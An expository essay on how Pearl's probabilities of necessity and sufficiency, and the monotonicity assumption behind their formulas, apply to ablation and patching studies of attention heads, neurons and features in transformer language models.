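# Monotonicity and the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency for transformer components

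## What necessity and sufficiency scores claim about a model component

The probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS) measure how far one event caused another. PN applies when the cause and the outcome both occurred, and is the chance that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause. PS applies when neither occurred, and is the chance that adding the cause would have produced the outcome. The computer scientist Judea Pearl formally defined both in *Probabilities of causation* (1999), with examples mostly from courts and epidemiology. A plaintiff who blames an exposure for an illness uses PN to argue that the illness would not have occurred without it. If a policy maker wants to know what the same exposure would do to healthy people, the relevant measure is PS.

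Papers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, often report that some part of a language model is "necessary" or "sufficient" for a behaviour. Whether such a report is a claim about the probability of necessity (PN) or the probability of sufficiency (PS) depends on what the researchers removed from the model and what they then counted.

### Components, and how to take one away

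Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. This vector is called the residual stream, and each layer of the network adds to it in two steps. First, several attention heads work in parallel to move information between positions. Each head computes how much weight to give each position in the text so far and adds a mixture weighted accordingly. Then an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer transforms the vector at each position separately and adds the result. In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the stream at any layer as the token's starting vector plus everything the heads and MLP layers have added up to that point, leaving aside some rescaling.

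Researchers also study smaller units, such as neurons, which are the individual hidden units of an MLP layer. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so many studies use features instead, usually directions in activation space that each correspond to one concept. "Component" here means an attention head, an MLP layer, a neuron or a learned feature. A circuit is a set of components and their connections that researchers claim carries out a behaviour.

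Ablating a component means replacing its output with a value meant to represent its absence, such as zero, its average output over many prompts, or its output on another prompt. The rest of the model then runs as usual, but later components receive an altered residual stream, so the measured effect includes any resulting changes in their outputs.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend using pairs of prompts, because a pair isolates one difference. For example, the clean prompt might be "The Colosseum is in" and the corrupted prompt "The Louvre is in". In noising, a researcher runs the Louvre prompt, saves one component's output, and pastes it into a run on the Colosseum prompt to see whether the model still answers "Rome". In denoising, the researcher pastes the component's Colosseum output into the Louvre run and checks whether this restores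 the answer "Rome". The background (the state of the rest of the network) is clean in noising and corrupted in denoising, apart from the paste's downstream effects.

### Four kinds of prompt

Given a set of prompts and a test of success, such as whether the model's most likely next token is correct, let Y1 be 1 if the model succeeds on a prompt with the component present and 0 if it fails. Let Y0 be the same with the component absent. Y1 and Y0 have four possible combinations. The last column of the table gives counts for a hypothetical attention head on 100 prompts that are hard for the model.

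| Kind of prompt | Y1 (present) | Y0 (absent) | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped | 1 | 0 | 18 |
| Harmed | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Always wrong | 0 | 0 | 80 |

Researchers in causal inference have long sorted patients this way. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025), for example, lists the same combinations for a medical-style treatment. A harmed prompt corresponds to its entry for an outcome that occurs "only if untreated".

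Let p1 be the success rate with the component present and p0 the rate with it absent. Here p1 is 0.20 and p0 is 0.02, so the accuracy drop, p1 minus p0, is 0.18. Prompts the model gets right in both cases count towards both rates, so they cancel in the subtraction. In general, the accuracy drop is the share of helped prompts minus the share of harmed prompts, and it doesn't give either share separately.

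### PN, PS and PNS for an attention head

The definitions in general use are those of Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*. They write x and y for the presence of the cause and of the outcome, and x′ and y′ for their absence. A subscript marks an intervention, so that y′ with subscript x′ reads "the outcome would be absent if someone made the cause absent". With these symbols,

- PN = P(y′ₓ′ | x, y)
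- PS = P(yₓ | x′, y′)
- PNS = P(yₓ, y′ₓ′)

The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the chance that the outcome would occur with the cause and would not occur without it. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) keeps the definitions of PNS, the probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS), and describes PNS as the joint probability of both potential outcomes. PN and PS each combine a fact about what did happen, written to the right of the conditioning bar, with a claim about what would have happened otherwise.

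For a component, a run of the model can supply either half:

- PN = P(Y0 = 0 | Y1 = 1). Of the prompts that the model gets right with the head in place, what share would it have got wrong without the head? This is helped / (helped + always right).
- PS = P(Y1 = 1 | Y0 = 0). Of the prompts that the model gets wrong without the head, what share would it have got right with the head? This is helped / (helped + always wrong).
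- PNS = P(Y1 = 1, Y0 = 0), the share of all prompts that are helped.

*Beyond Sufficiency* (2026) applies the same form, with an intervention on both sides of the conditioning bar, to masks that keep or hide parts of a time series.

The invented head has a PN of 18/20, or 0.90, and a PS of 18/98, or about 0.18. Nearly every success depends on the head, but supplying it to a model that lacks it corrects fewer than one failure in five. Pearl's familiar example of the same pattern is oxygen in a room where a fire breaks out. The fire would not have broken out without oxygen, but oxygen seldom produces a fire. In his account, PS measures the presence of an active process capable of producing the effect, and PN measures the absence of alternative processes that could sustain the effect without the cause.

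Suppose we test the head on 100 easier prompts, with 18 helped as before, 80 always right and 2 always wrong. The scores swap, with PN now 0.18 and PS 0.90. Something else in the network usually supplies the answer, perhaps a backup head of the kind that Heimersheim and Nanda describe, which takes over when a researcher disrupts the main one. The accuracy drop is 0.18 on both prompt sets, so anyone who reads it as "how necessary the head is" would miss the difference between them.

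Rewriting Tian and Pearl's formulas in terms of Y1 and Y0 relies on exogeneity, the assumption that whether the cause is present is unrelated to how the outcome would respond to it. Tian and Pearl define exogeneity by two equalities: the success rate among cases where the cause is present equals the rate that would result from making it present everywhere, and likewise for absence. Their stronger version requires the pair (Y1, Y0) to be jointly independent of whether the cause is present. Both versions hold by design when a researcher runs every prompt in both states or chooses at random which prompts get the ablation. They can fail when the researcher only observes the model. For example, if a feature tends to be active on difficult prompts, the model can do worse where the feature is active even if the feature helps every time.

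The other assumption is monotonicity. In Tian and Pearl's definition, this means there is no case in which the outcome does not occur with the cause present but would occur with it absent. Epidemiologists call this "no prevention", meaning that the exposure protects nobody from the disease. For a component, it means that the prompt set contains no harmed prompts. A good average does not establish this, because the condition must hold for every prompt. A head with an accuracy drop of 0.18 may harm many prompts, as long as it helps 18 more per hundred than it harms.

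### Other quantities with the same names

In much of interpretability, "necessary" describes an average effect. Barez and colleagues call a circuit causally necessary if ablating it degrades the behaviour. Their proposed Necessity Score is 1 minus the ratio of average performance with the ablation to average performance without it. If performance is success or failure, the score is (p1 − p0)/p1. For the invented head on hard prompts, the score is 0.90, which equals PN because there are no harmed prompts.

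The Necessity Score and PN can differ even when the averages stay the same. Another head, with p1 = 0.60 and p0 = 0.40, has a Necessity Score of 0.33. If this head harms no prompts, then out of 100 prompts 20 are helped, 40 are always right and 40 are always wrong, so PN is 20/60, which is also 0.33. But the same averages also fit 50 helped, 30 harmed, 10 always right and 10 always wrong, which makes PN 50/60, or 0.83. In that case, the score greatly understates the share of the model's successes that depend on the head, and it doesn't show that the head causes errors on 30 prompts.

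Performance also need not be measured as success or failure. *HydraHead* (2026) measures what it calls a head's causal necessity by the fall in logit difference, the margin between the model's raw scores for the correct answer and a chosen wrong one. Suppose that ablating a head cuts this margin from 5 to 3 on every prompt, but the correct answer still scores highest each time. The drop is large and consistent, yet PN is zero because the model is right on every prompt with or without the head. Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things, and a reader who sees only the word "necessary" cannot tell which is meant.

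The meaning of "sufficient" varies even more, mainly because researchers disagree about what the rest of the network should be doing. The Sufficiency Score of Barez and colleagues is the fraction of the original performance that remains when everything outside the chosen components takes reference values. PS, as defined above for a head, concerns putting the head back into an otherwise intact network. A single head running alone would probably have a Sufficiency Score close to zero, whatever its PS.

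Noising and denoising raise the same difficulty. Heimersheim and Nanda say that noising tests whether activations are "necessary to maintain" a behaviour and denoising tests whether they are "sufficient to restore" it, and they warn that neither property implies the other. In their toy example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random words. Noising the head breaks the answer, and putting its proper output back restores it, so against a clean background the prompt is helped and the head's PS is 1. Denoising the head alone does not restore the answer, because "Peace" is still missing, so against a corrupted background the prompt is always wrong and PS is 0. Because the same head can have either PS on the same task, a component's PS means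 little unless one knows the background.

In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) call a circuit necessary if ablating it removes the behaviour, and sufficient if adding it to some minimal, well-understood subnetwork, which may be empty, produces the behaviour. By these definitions, a circuit is necessary but not sufficient if it is the only one that performs a step of a task, and sufficient but not necessary if it duplicates work done elsewhere. They mainly study bigram predictions, which are guesses at the next token from the current token only. In Pythia 1B, a subnetwork with 0.17% of the parameters outside the embeddings reproduces these predictions closely (a token-by-token correlation of 0.959 with the bigram model), and ablating bigram subnetworks badly damages language modelling. In their appendix, they describe the subnetworks as sufficient for bigram predictions and necessary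 for next-token prediction in general. These claims concern two different outcomes, whereas PN and PS for a component refer to the same outcome.

*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) sets out Pearl's definitions, then uses the names "probability of necessity" and "probability of sufficiency" for different quantities. Its PS is the probability of the outcome given the factor, and its PN is the probability of the factor given the outcome. The paper likens them to precision and recall, the standard measures of a classifier, and neither involves a counterfactual. On the easier prompts, with 100 runs in each state, the model succeeds 98 times with the head and 80 times without it. The recall version of PN is therefore 98/178, or 0.55, while Pearl's PN is 0.18. The recall version also depends on how many runs of each kind are pooled. Doubling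 the number of ablated runs, at the same success rate, lowers it to 0.38, although the head has not changed. The paper defends its definitions on the ground that necessity and sufficiency have legitimate logical and probabilistic senses besides the causal one. That is reasonable, but a recall of 0.55 should not go into a table beside a PN of 0.18.

### Averages and single prompts

PN is a claim about individual prompts, that the model answered a prompt correctly and would have answered it incorrectly without the head. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) places such claims on the counterfactual rung of Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions, one rung above the claims that ablation and patching usually support, which are about average effects over a set of prompts. The standard formulas for PN and PS derive the counterfactual claim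 from these averages by assuming exogeneity and monotonicity.

Tian and Pearl complained that the literature on attributing disease to exposure rarely stated the assumptions behind such formulas. *Position* (2026) similarly argues that in mechanistic interpretability, causal vocabulary has spread faster than statements of the conditions under which the causal claims follow. Exogeneity is easy to secure by experiment. Monotonicity is harder to establish, since p1 < p0 refutes it but no values of p1 and p0 can confirm it.

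Transformer components may violate monotonicity by helping the model on some prompts and hurting it on others. Whether monotonicity holds matters a great deal in medicine, because nobody can observe the same patient with and without a drug at the same time. A researcher with access to a model's internals can run the same prompt with and without an attention head, and so may not need to assume monotonicity at all.

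## What the monotonicity assumption adds: formulas and bounds

A researcher who knows only the success rates with a component present (p1) and absent (p0) cannot directly count the prompts it helps and harms. In 1999, Pearl worked out what such rates imply for PN, PS and PNS. A year later, Tian and Pearl narrowed his bounds using weaker assumptions.

If a model gets 80 of 100 prompts right with a component and 60 right without it, then that component has p1 = 0.80 and p0 = 0.60.

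### Helped minus harmed

Each success rate is the sum of two shares:

- p1 = helped + always right
- p0 = harmed + always right

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

p1 − p0 = helped − harmed.

In the example, helped prompts outnumber harmed ones by 20 in 100. The four shares are unknown, and only three equations constrain them, the two above and the requirement that the shares add up to 1. Let d be the harmed share. Then the helped share is 0.20 + d, the always-right share is 0.60 − d, and the always-wrong share is 0.20 − d. No share can be negative, so d lies between 0 and 0.20. The table gives three of the possibilities.

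| Harmed (d) | Helped (PNS) | Always right | Always wrong | PN | PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

All three rows have the same success rates. PN is the helped share divided by 0.80, the success rate with the component, and PS is the helped share divided by 0.40, the failure rate without it. Both divisors are known, so d is the only unknown.

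### The formulas under monotonicity

Monotonicity means that d is zero, which leaves only the top row. In general,

- PNS = p1 − p0
- PN = (p1 − p0) / p1
- PS = (p1 − p0) / (1 − p0)

For the example these come to 0.20, 0.25 and 0.50.

Pearl proves the first formula with an argument about sets. If the component never turns a success into a failure, every prompt that succeeds without it also succeeds with it. The successes with the component are therefore the successes without it plus the helped prompts, and these two groups don't overlap, so p1 = p0 + PNS. The formulas for PN and PS then follow by division. In general, this step requires strong exogeneity. Tian and Pearl prove that weak exogeneity is enough under monotonicity, because the two together imply strong exogeneity.

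Epidemiologists had long used all three expressions, calling p1 − p0 the risk difference, the PN formula the excess risk ratio and the PS formula the relative difference. The relative difference also matches what the psychologist P. W. Cheng calls "causal power". The Necessity Score of Barez and colleagues, when applied to success or failure, is the excess risk ratio. Because these ratios are calculated from just two rates, none of them measures attribution without further assumptions.

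*Bounds and Identification of Joint Probabilities of Potential Outcomes and Observed Variables* (2026) extends monotonicity to causes and outcomes with more than two levels, and finds that it adds exactly as many independent linear equations as are missing from the data. When the cause and outcome each have two levels, only one equation is missing, so the single assumption "harmed = 0" is enough.

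*Causal Inference* (2025) points out that a causal graph cannot directly express monotonicity, so a diagram of the network cannot supply the assumption. An arrow from a head to the model's answer means that the head can affect the answer, and the arrow looks the same whether the head helps on every prompt or harms on a third of them.

### The range without monotonicity

If harmed prompts are possible, every row of the table is possible too, and each score has a range. Pearl gets the range for PNS from a fact about any two events A and B. The probability that both occur is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1. Let A be success with the component, which has probability p1, and B be failure without it, which has probability 1 − p0. A prompt on which both occur is a helped prompt, so

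max(0, p1 − p0) ≤ PNS ≤ min(p1, 1 − p0).

Dividing all three parts by p1 gives the range for PN, and dividing them by 1 − p0 gives the range for PS. In the example, PNS lies between 0.20 and 0.40, PN between 0.25 and 0.50, and PS between 0.50 and 1. Tian and Pearl credit the range for PN to Robins and Greenland, who published it in 1989.

When p1 is at least p0, the monotonicity formula gives the lower end of each range, so a researcher who wrongly assumes monotonicity will understate all three scores. Because the averages are fixed, each extra harmed prompt requires an extra helped prompt to offset it, which raises the component's necessity score. In the bottom row of the table, half of the model's successes depend on the component, and so do all 20 of its failures.

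Some conclusions hold whatever the harmed share is. Courts have often held an exposure responsible for a disease when it more than doubles the risk. Tian and Pearl show that this rule is conservative, because PN exceeds 0.5 whenever p1/p0 exceeds 2, even without monotonicity. So if ablating a component cuts the success rate by more than half, most of the model's successes on those prompts depend on the component. In the example, the ratio is only 1.33 and the upper bound on PN is exactly 0.50, so the component cannot be necessary for a majority of successes.

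The monotonicity assumption matters more when the two rates leave a wider range for PNS. On a harmed prompt, the model fails with the component and succeeds without it, so the harmed share cannot exceed the smaller of 1 − p1 and p0. When p1 is at least p0, this smaller number is also the width of the range for PNS. If p1 were 0.98 instead of 0.80, PNS would lie between 0.38 and 0.40 without the assumption, so adding it would make little difference. The range is widest when both rates are near one half.

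Pearl's coin bet is an extreme case. We bet a dollar on the toss of a fair coin, so we win half the time whichever way we bet. Under the usual rules, betting heads instead of tails turns a loss into a win whenever the coin lands heads, and a win into a loss whenever it lands tails. PNS is then 0.5, while PN and PS are both 1. Now suppose the bookie pays out whenever the coin lands heads, regardless of our bet. We still win half the time with either bet, but all three scores are zero. The bounds for PNS in this case are 0 and 0.5, so the bookie's rules give the lower bound and the usual rules give the upper. Similarly, an attention head with an accuracy drop of zero could determine whether the answer is correct on every prompt or on none.

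### Tian and Pearl's linear programme

Finding the limits of d was a small problem in linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a quantity when the unknowns must satisfy linear equations and inequalities. Tian and Pearl set up a larger problem of this kind to combine data from experiments, in which someone sets the cause, with data from observations, in which nobody intervenes.

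Suppose a learned feature, when left alone, is active on some prompts and inactive on others. Each prompt is one of the four kinds, so there are eight combinations of kind and natural activity, and the share of prompts in each is unknown. These shares satisfy the following constraints.

- The eight shares are at least zero and add up to 1.
- Observation fixes how often the feature is active with a success, active with a failure, inactive with a success and inactive with a failure.
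- Experiment fixes p1 and p0, the success rates when a researcher forces the feature on everywhere and off everywhere.

PNS is the sum of the two helped shares. PN is the helped share with the feature naturally active, divided by the share of prompts on which the feature is active and the model succeeds. PS is the helped share with the feature naturally inactive, divided by the share of prompts on which the feature is inactive and the model fails. Monotonicity would set both harmed shares to zero, and exogeneity would add equations linking the observed rates to p1 and p0.

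Tian and Pearl solved the problem with a program by Alexander Balke that returns bounds as formulas, not just as numbers for one dataset. It finds the formulas by listing the corners of the region of allowed solutions to the dual, a companion problem with the same optimum. Because each optimum is global, the bounds are sharp. Some assignment of the eight shares reaches each end of a range while satisfying every constraint, so narrowing the range requires more data or a further assumption.

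### Adding observations to experiments

Write x for "the feature is naturally active", y for "the model succeeds", and s for the success rate when nobody intervenes. Tian and Pearl obtain, with no assumption of exogeneity or monotonicity,

- PNS ≥ max(0, p1 − p0, s − p0, p1 − s)
- PNS ≤ min(p1, 1 − p0, P(x, y) + P(x′, y′), p1 − p0 + P(x, y′) + P(x′, y))
- (s − p0) / P(x, y) ≤ PN ≤ (1 − p0 − P(x′, y′)) / P(x, y)

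with the limits on PN cut off at 0 and 1.

Suppose the component with p1 = 0.80 and p0 = 0.60 is a feature naturally active on 50 of 100 prompts. Without intervention, the model succeeds on 48 of those 50 prompts and on 42 of the other 50, so s = 0.90. These observations raise the lower limit for PNS from 0.20 to 0.30 and leave the upper limit at 0.40. PN now lies between 0.63 and 0.67.

PN becomes so precise because forcing the feature off can change the outcome only on the 50 prompts where the feature is naturally active. Forcing it off everywhere reduces the successes from 90 to 60, so at least 30 of the 48 successes among those 50 prompts needed the feature. The number could be as high as 32, if forcing the feature off also turned the 2 failures into successes. The monotonicity formula for PN, applied to p1 and p0 alone, gives 0.25. That figure is for an average prompt with the feature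 forced on, whereas the figure of about 0.65 is for prompts on which the network activated the feature itself. The observations here don't narrow PS, which could be anything from 0 to 1.

Tian and Pearl give the example of a drug suspected of killing a patient. In the experiment, 16 patients per thousand die with the drug and 14 without it, so the PN formula gives 0.125. Among patients who choose for themselves, 2 per thousand die with the drug and 28 without it. The combined bounds put PN at exactly 1 without assuming monotonicity, because these figures are possible only if the terminally ill avoid the drug, which means that any patient who chose it and died would have lived without it. Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived the numbers to illustrate the bounds.

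Observational data can also narrow the bounds a great deal when the numbers are more moderate. In *Probabilities of Causation: Role of Observational Data*, Li and Pearl (2022) consider a hypothetical vaccine with which 53% of people stay well, compared with 48% without it. The experiment alone puts PNS between 0.05 and 0.52. Adding an observational study in which only 20% of people stay well narrows the range to between 0.33 and 0.41. Li and Pearl also give formulas for how much the bounds can be expected to narrow, before the observational data are collected, assuming that all possible values of the observed quantities are equally likely. For rates of 0.80 and 0.60, the lower bound rises by about 0.07 on average and the upper bound falls by 0.05. I would not rely on that assumption for a trained network, because it may well activate its features where they help.

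All of these combined bounds assume consistency, meaning that forcing the feature into the state it already had leaves the output unchanged. This holds for a patient who would have taken the drug anyway, but it can fail for a feature because forcing it on usually means choosing a strength, and the natural strength varies from prompt to prompt. If the chosen and natural strengths differ enough to change answers, the experiment and the observations involve different causes, and the bounds no longer apply.

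### What the averages can reveal about monotonicity

A negative accuracy drop refutes monotonicity, and it also sets a minimum for the harm: because the helped share cannot be below zero, the harmed share is at least p0 − p1. If the example's rates were the other way round, with 0.60 present and 0.80 absent, the component would harm at least 20 prompts in 100. (When the two rates come from different samples of prompts, a small negative drop may just be noise.)

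A positive drop doesn't confirm monotonicity. Every row of the table has a drop of 0.20, but only the top row has no harmed prompts. *What's the Harm?* (2022) makes the same point about policies and treatments, which may hurt a sizeable group even when their average effect is zero. Even a randomised experiment can only bound the share of people harmed, so the paper tightens the bounds using characteristics known before the treatment.

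Prompt length could be such a characteristic. Suppose half of the prompts are short, with success rates of 0.95 with the component and 0.45 without it, and the other half are long, with rates of 0.65 and 0.75. The overall rates are still 0.80 and 0.60. But removing the component raises the success rate on long prompts by 0.10, so the component harms at least a tenth of them, or 5% of all prompts. Monotonicity therefore fails, and the lower limit for PNS rises from 0.20 to 0.25.

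When we estimate bounds group by group, the lower bound for each group is max(0, p1 − p0). This can't be negative, so in a group with no real effect, random error can only push the estimate up. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) handles this with a "margin condition", which limits how many cases can lie close to the points where the formulas switch from one expression to another. Many components probably have almost no effect on large groups of prompts, so this condition may be hard to defend for them.

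Observational data provide another check. If the component never harms, forcing it on everywhere cannot lower the success rate and forcing it off everywhere cannot raise it, so Pearl requires p1 ≥ s ≥ p0. The feature with s = 0.90 fails this check because forcing it on cuts the success rate to 0.80. Forcing it on must therefore break at least 10 of every 100 prompts, all of them prompts on which the feature was inactive. Passing the check proves little because, except at extreme rates, any data that pass fit both a model in which some prompts are harmed and a model in which none are.

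Li and Pearl's vaccine fails the same check, because s is 0.20 and p0 is 0.48. The vaccine protects at least 33% of people, and Li and Pearl conclude from this that it is effective. But the share of people helped exceeds the share harmed by 5 percentage points, so at least 28% of people would stay well only if they were not vaccinated. A high PNS alone is a poor reason to recommend a vaccine or keep a component.

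### Other routes to a single value

Monotonicity is sufficient to give PN, PS and PNS single values, but other conditions also work. Some papers on language models nevertheless describe it as indispensable. *Does Reasoning Emerge?* (2024) states that the three scores are not identifiable "unless Y is monotonic with respect to X" and both kinds of data are available. *Beyond Surface Structure* (2024) makes a similar statement about estimating PN and PS from observational data. Both papers are right that averages do not determine the scores in general.

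If p0 = 0 or p1 = 1, the upper and lower bounds meet. Averages can confirm monotonicity only at these rates. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), which scores the written steps that a model produces before its answer, proves a lemma for the case p1 = 1. If the correct chain of steps always leads to the correct answer, then PNS is 1 minus the success rate with a corrupted step. The lemma does not need to assume monotonicity, because a model that never fails with the cause present has no harmed cases. A researcher can also produce p1 = 1 by keeping only the prompts that the intact model gets right, but this merely removes any harmed prompts from the set.

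At the opposite extremes, the scores can be exact although monotonicity is false. With p1 = 0.90 and p0 = 1, the component harms a tenth of the prompts and helps none, so PNS and PN are both zero. (PS has no value, because the model never fails without the component.)

Independence is an alternative to monotonicity. If Y1 and Y0 are independent, the helped share is p1 × (1 − p0). In the example, PNS is 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.32, PN is 0.40 and PS is 0.80, as in the middle row of the table. The scores have single values even though monotonicity fails, since the harmed share is 0.12. Tian and Wu (2024), in *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation*, use a weaker version, in which Y1 and Y0 need to be independent only among cases with the same covariates (characteristics measured beforehand). They note that neither this assumption nor monotonicity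 implies the other.

With covariates, one multiplies within each group and then averages the products. For the short and long prompts above, the products are 0.95 × 0.55 and 0.65 × 0.25, which average to a PNS of 0.34. PN is then 0.43 and PS is 0.86. The choice of groups has changed the PNS from 0.32 to 0.34, and one cannot tell from the averages which figure is closer to the truth.

Independence without covariates is hard to believe for transformer components. Some prompts are easier than others, so a prompt that succeeds with the component is more likely than average to succeed without it. This positive association means fewer helped prompts than the product predicts. Covariates would remove much of the association only if they captured nearly everything that makes a prompt hard for that model. Tian and Wu also show that the independence assumption permits more precise estimates of PN than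 monotonicity does from the same amount of data, but this result concerns sampling error and gives no reason to think the assumption is true.

With two binary exposures, there are sixteen possible types of individual. *Assessing Interactive Causes of an Occurred Outcome Due to Two Binary Exposures* (2026) replaces monotonicity with the assumption that these hidden types are statistically distinguishable, for example because they occur in different proportions. This might suit a study of two interacting heads, but researchers would still have to argue that the types differ in the required way.

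A weaker, stochastic version of monotonicity requires only that the component does not lower the probability of success in any situation, which suits models that sample their answers at random. Pearl reports that Robins and Greenland found this version too weak to identify PN. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* also obtains only ranges, not exact values, under this assumption, with the ordinary monotonicity formula at the lower end of each. The upper end is higher because chance can make a component decisive in one run and irrelevant in the next on the same prompt.

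Pearl could give exact scores for the coin bet, even though it is not monotonic, because he knew the payout rule. For a transformer, the network itself is the rule, so a researcher can find d by running each prompt with the component in both states and counting the results.

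## Choosing what counts as present, absent and successful

A researcher who can run every prompt with and without a component still has to decide what "without" means and which answers count as correct. These decisions determine Y1 and Y0, so they can create or remove harmed prompts.

### Three definitions of the cause

Most studies compare an intact component with an ablated one. This causes a difficulty for PS, which concerns cases where the cause was absent and the outcome failed. In an unmodified model the component is always present, so no such case occurs until someone creates it. The difficulty shows up in the general bounds on PS, which need neither exogeneity nor monotonicity. Shu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Identification of Probabilities of Causation*, write them, with the limits cut off at 0 and 1, as

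(P(y′) − P(y′ₓ)) / P(x′, y′) ≤ PS ≤ (P(yₓ) − P(x, y)) / P(x′, y′).

For a component that is never naturally absent, P(x′, y′) is zero and PS has no value.

The version of PS used so far for a head, P(Y1 = 1 | Y0 = 0), avoids the difficulty by starting from an ablated model. It is the share of that model's failures that restoring the head repairs. The ablation itself caused the repaired failures, so this version of PS has no bearing on the model's failures in ordinary use, where the head is already present.

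The restated PS is also trivial when the intact model is always right, because restoration then repairs every failure. In indirect object identification (IOI), for example, the model should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) reports baseline accuracy of 100% on IOI for all five of its main models, which have two to four billion parameters. At that baseline, PS is 1 for any component whose ablation causes even one error. There can also be no harmed prompts, so IOI cannot test monotonicity in these models.

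Patching uses a different contrast. The component is present in both states, and only the prompt that supplied its output changes, as with the Colosseum and Louvre prompts. The scores then concern whatever information separates the two prompts. A head that only signals that a city should come next would produce the same output on both and get a PN of zero, even if setting its output to zero would ruin every answer. (Noising and denoising are separate contrasts again, because their backgrounds differ.)

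With features and neurons, one can also compare prompts on which the unit is naturally active with prompts on which it is not. Pearl's condition for PS now occurs without any intervention, but exogeneity fails, because the prompt determines both whether the feature is active and how hard the question is. Suppose that half of 100 prompts are hard, and that a feature is active on 40 of the hard prompts and 10 of the easy ones. With the feature on, the model gets all the easy prompts and half of the hard ones right. With it off, the model gets 90% of the easy prompts and 30% of the hard ones right. Forcing the feature on everywhere therefore gives 75 successes, and forcing it off everywhere gives 60. But someone who only observes the model will see about 30 successes on the 50 active prompts and 39 on the 50 inactive ones, which makes the feature look harmful and monotonicity look false.

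Watson and colleagues calculate their frequency-based scores directly from such observations. Here the scores would be 0.60 for sufficiency and 0.43 for necessity, and both would reflect the difficulty of the prompts as well as the feature's effect.

One remedy is to require exogeneity only among cases with the same covariates, a conditional form that Kawakami, Kuroki and Tian (2024) use in *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous and Vector Variables*. In the example above, it would be enough to compare hard prompts with other hard prompts. In a real model, nobody knows the full list of covariates, and conditioning on the entire prompt leaves nothing to compare because a network normally computes the same activation each time it reads the same text.

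Intervening on the feature is safer. *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (2024) defines PN, PS and PNS for features in the last layer of a text classifier, using a mask that removes one feature and leaves the input and the other features unchanged. Intervention is the only option for some units, such as neurons that are always on, because their absence never occurs naturally. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) sets aside 17 such "always on" neurons in its ablation tests.

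### What to put in the component's place

Replacing a component's output with zero is called zero ablation, and replacing it with its mean is called mean ablation. Resample ablation uses the component's output on another prompt drawn at random, while counterfactual ablation uses its output on a matched prompt, such as the Louvre prompt for the Colosseum one. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) propose optimal ablation, which uses the constant that keeps the ablated model's predictions as close as possible, on average, to those of the intact model. They find this constant by gradient descent.

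Li and Janson's argument for it starts from two ways a replacement value can do damage. It deletes information about the prompt that later layers needed, and it can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. Later layers may then process the prompt as if it were a different one, or they may receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training and produce incoherent activations.

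Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all replace a component's output with a value unrelated to the current prompt, so all four delete the same information. The average loss from a randomly drawn replacement is the average of the losses from using each possible draw as a constant, so it can't be lower than the loss from the best constant. Optimal ablation uses that best constant, and Li and Janson conclude that any loss beyond its own comes entirely from spoofing. On IOI in GPT-2 small, this excess was most of the loss under the other three methods. For the median head or MLP layer, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of that under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation.

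Spoofing can inflate PN by turning an always-right prompt into a helped one. It can also create harmed prompts by chance. Suppose the intact model answers "Milan" when the correct answer is "Rome", and the replacement value happens to come from a prompt about Rome. The ablated model may then answer "Rome", and the prompt would count as harmed even if the component had nothing to do with the original mistake.

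Optimal ablation reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, as Li and Janson acknowledge, because every replacement value may carry some information. It also minimises an average distance from the model's own predictions rather than the number of harmed prompts, so the constant it selects can still push a few prompts towards the right answer by accident.

The choice of replacement can determine in advance whether monotonicity is possible. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested a model that recalls which of three sports a famous player plays. When they replaced all of the model's activations with means, accuracy was about 33%, the rate for guessing. When they used activations resampled from another prompt, accuracy was 0%, because that prompt always named a player of a different sport. A prompt is harmed if the intact model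 gets it wrong but the model with replaced activations gets it right. This can't happen if p0 is zero, but if p0 is a third, the lucky guesses will include some prompts that the intact model gets wrong.

Miller and colleagues also examined a well-known circuit for IOI in GPT-2 small, published by Wang and colleagues in 2023. The original test replaced every head outside the circuit with its mean output, except at the token positions that the circuit specifies, and 87% of the logit difference survived. Small changes to the test moved this figure a long way:

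- Ablating connections between components, instead of whole components, gave a median well above 100%.
- Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically significant only for whole components.
- Ablating at every token position also lowered the scores.
- Taking the percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave much higher scores than taking the percentage of the averages.

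Scores also varied from prompt to prompt. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. These circuit scores are not values of PN or PS, but anyone who calculates PN for a circuit has to make the same choices.

There is often no correct setting. Miller and colleagues give the example of a tiny hand-built transformer that reports what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the tokens' positions, which are the same for every prompt. The connection is necessary under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but unnecessary under resampling, which puts the same information back. Which answer is right depends on whether working out positions is part of the task.

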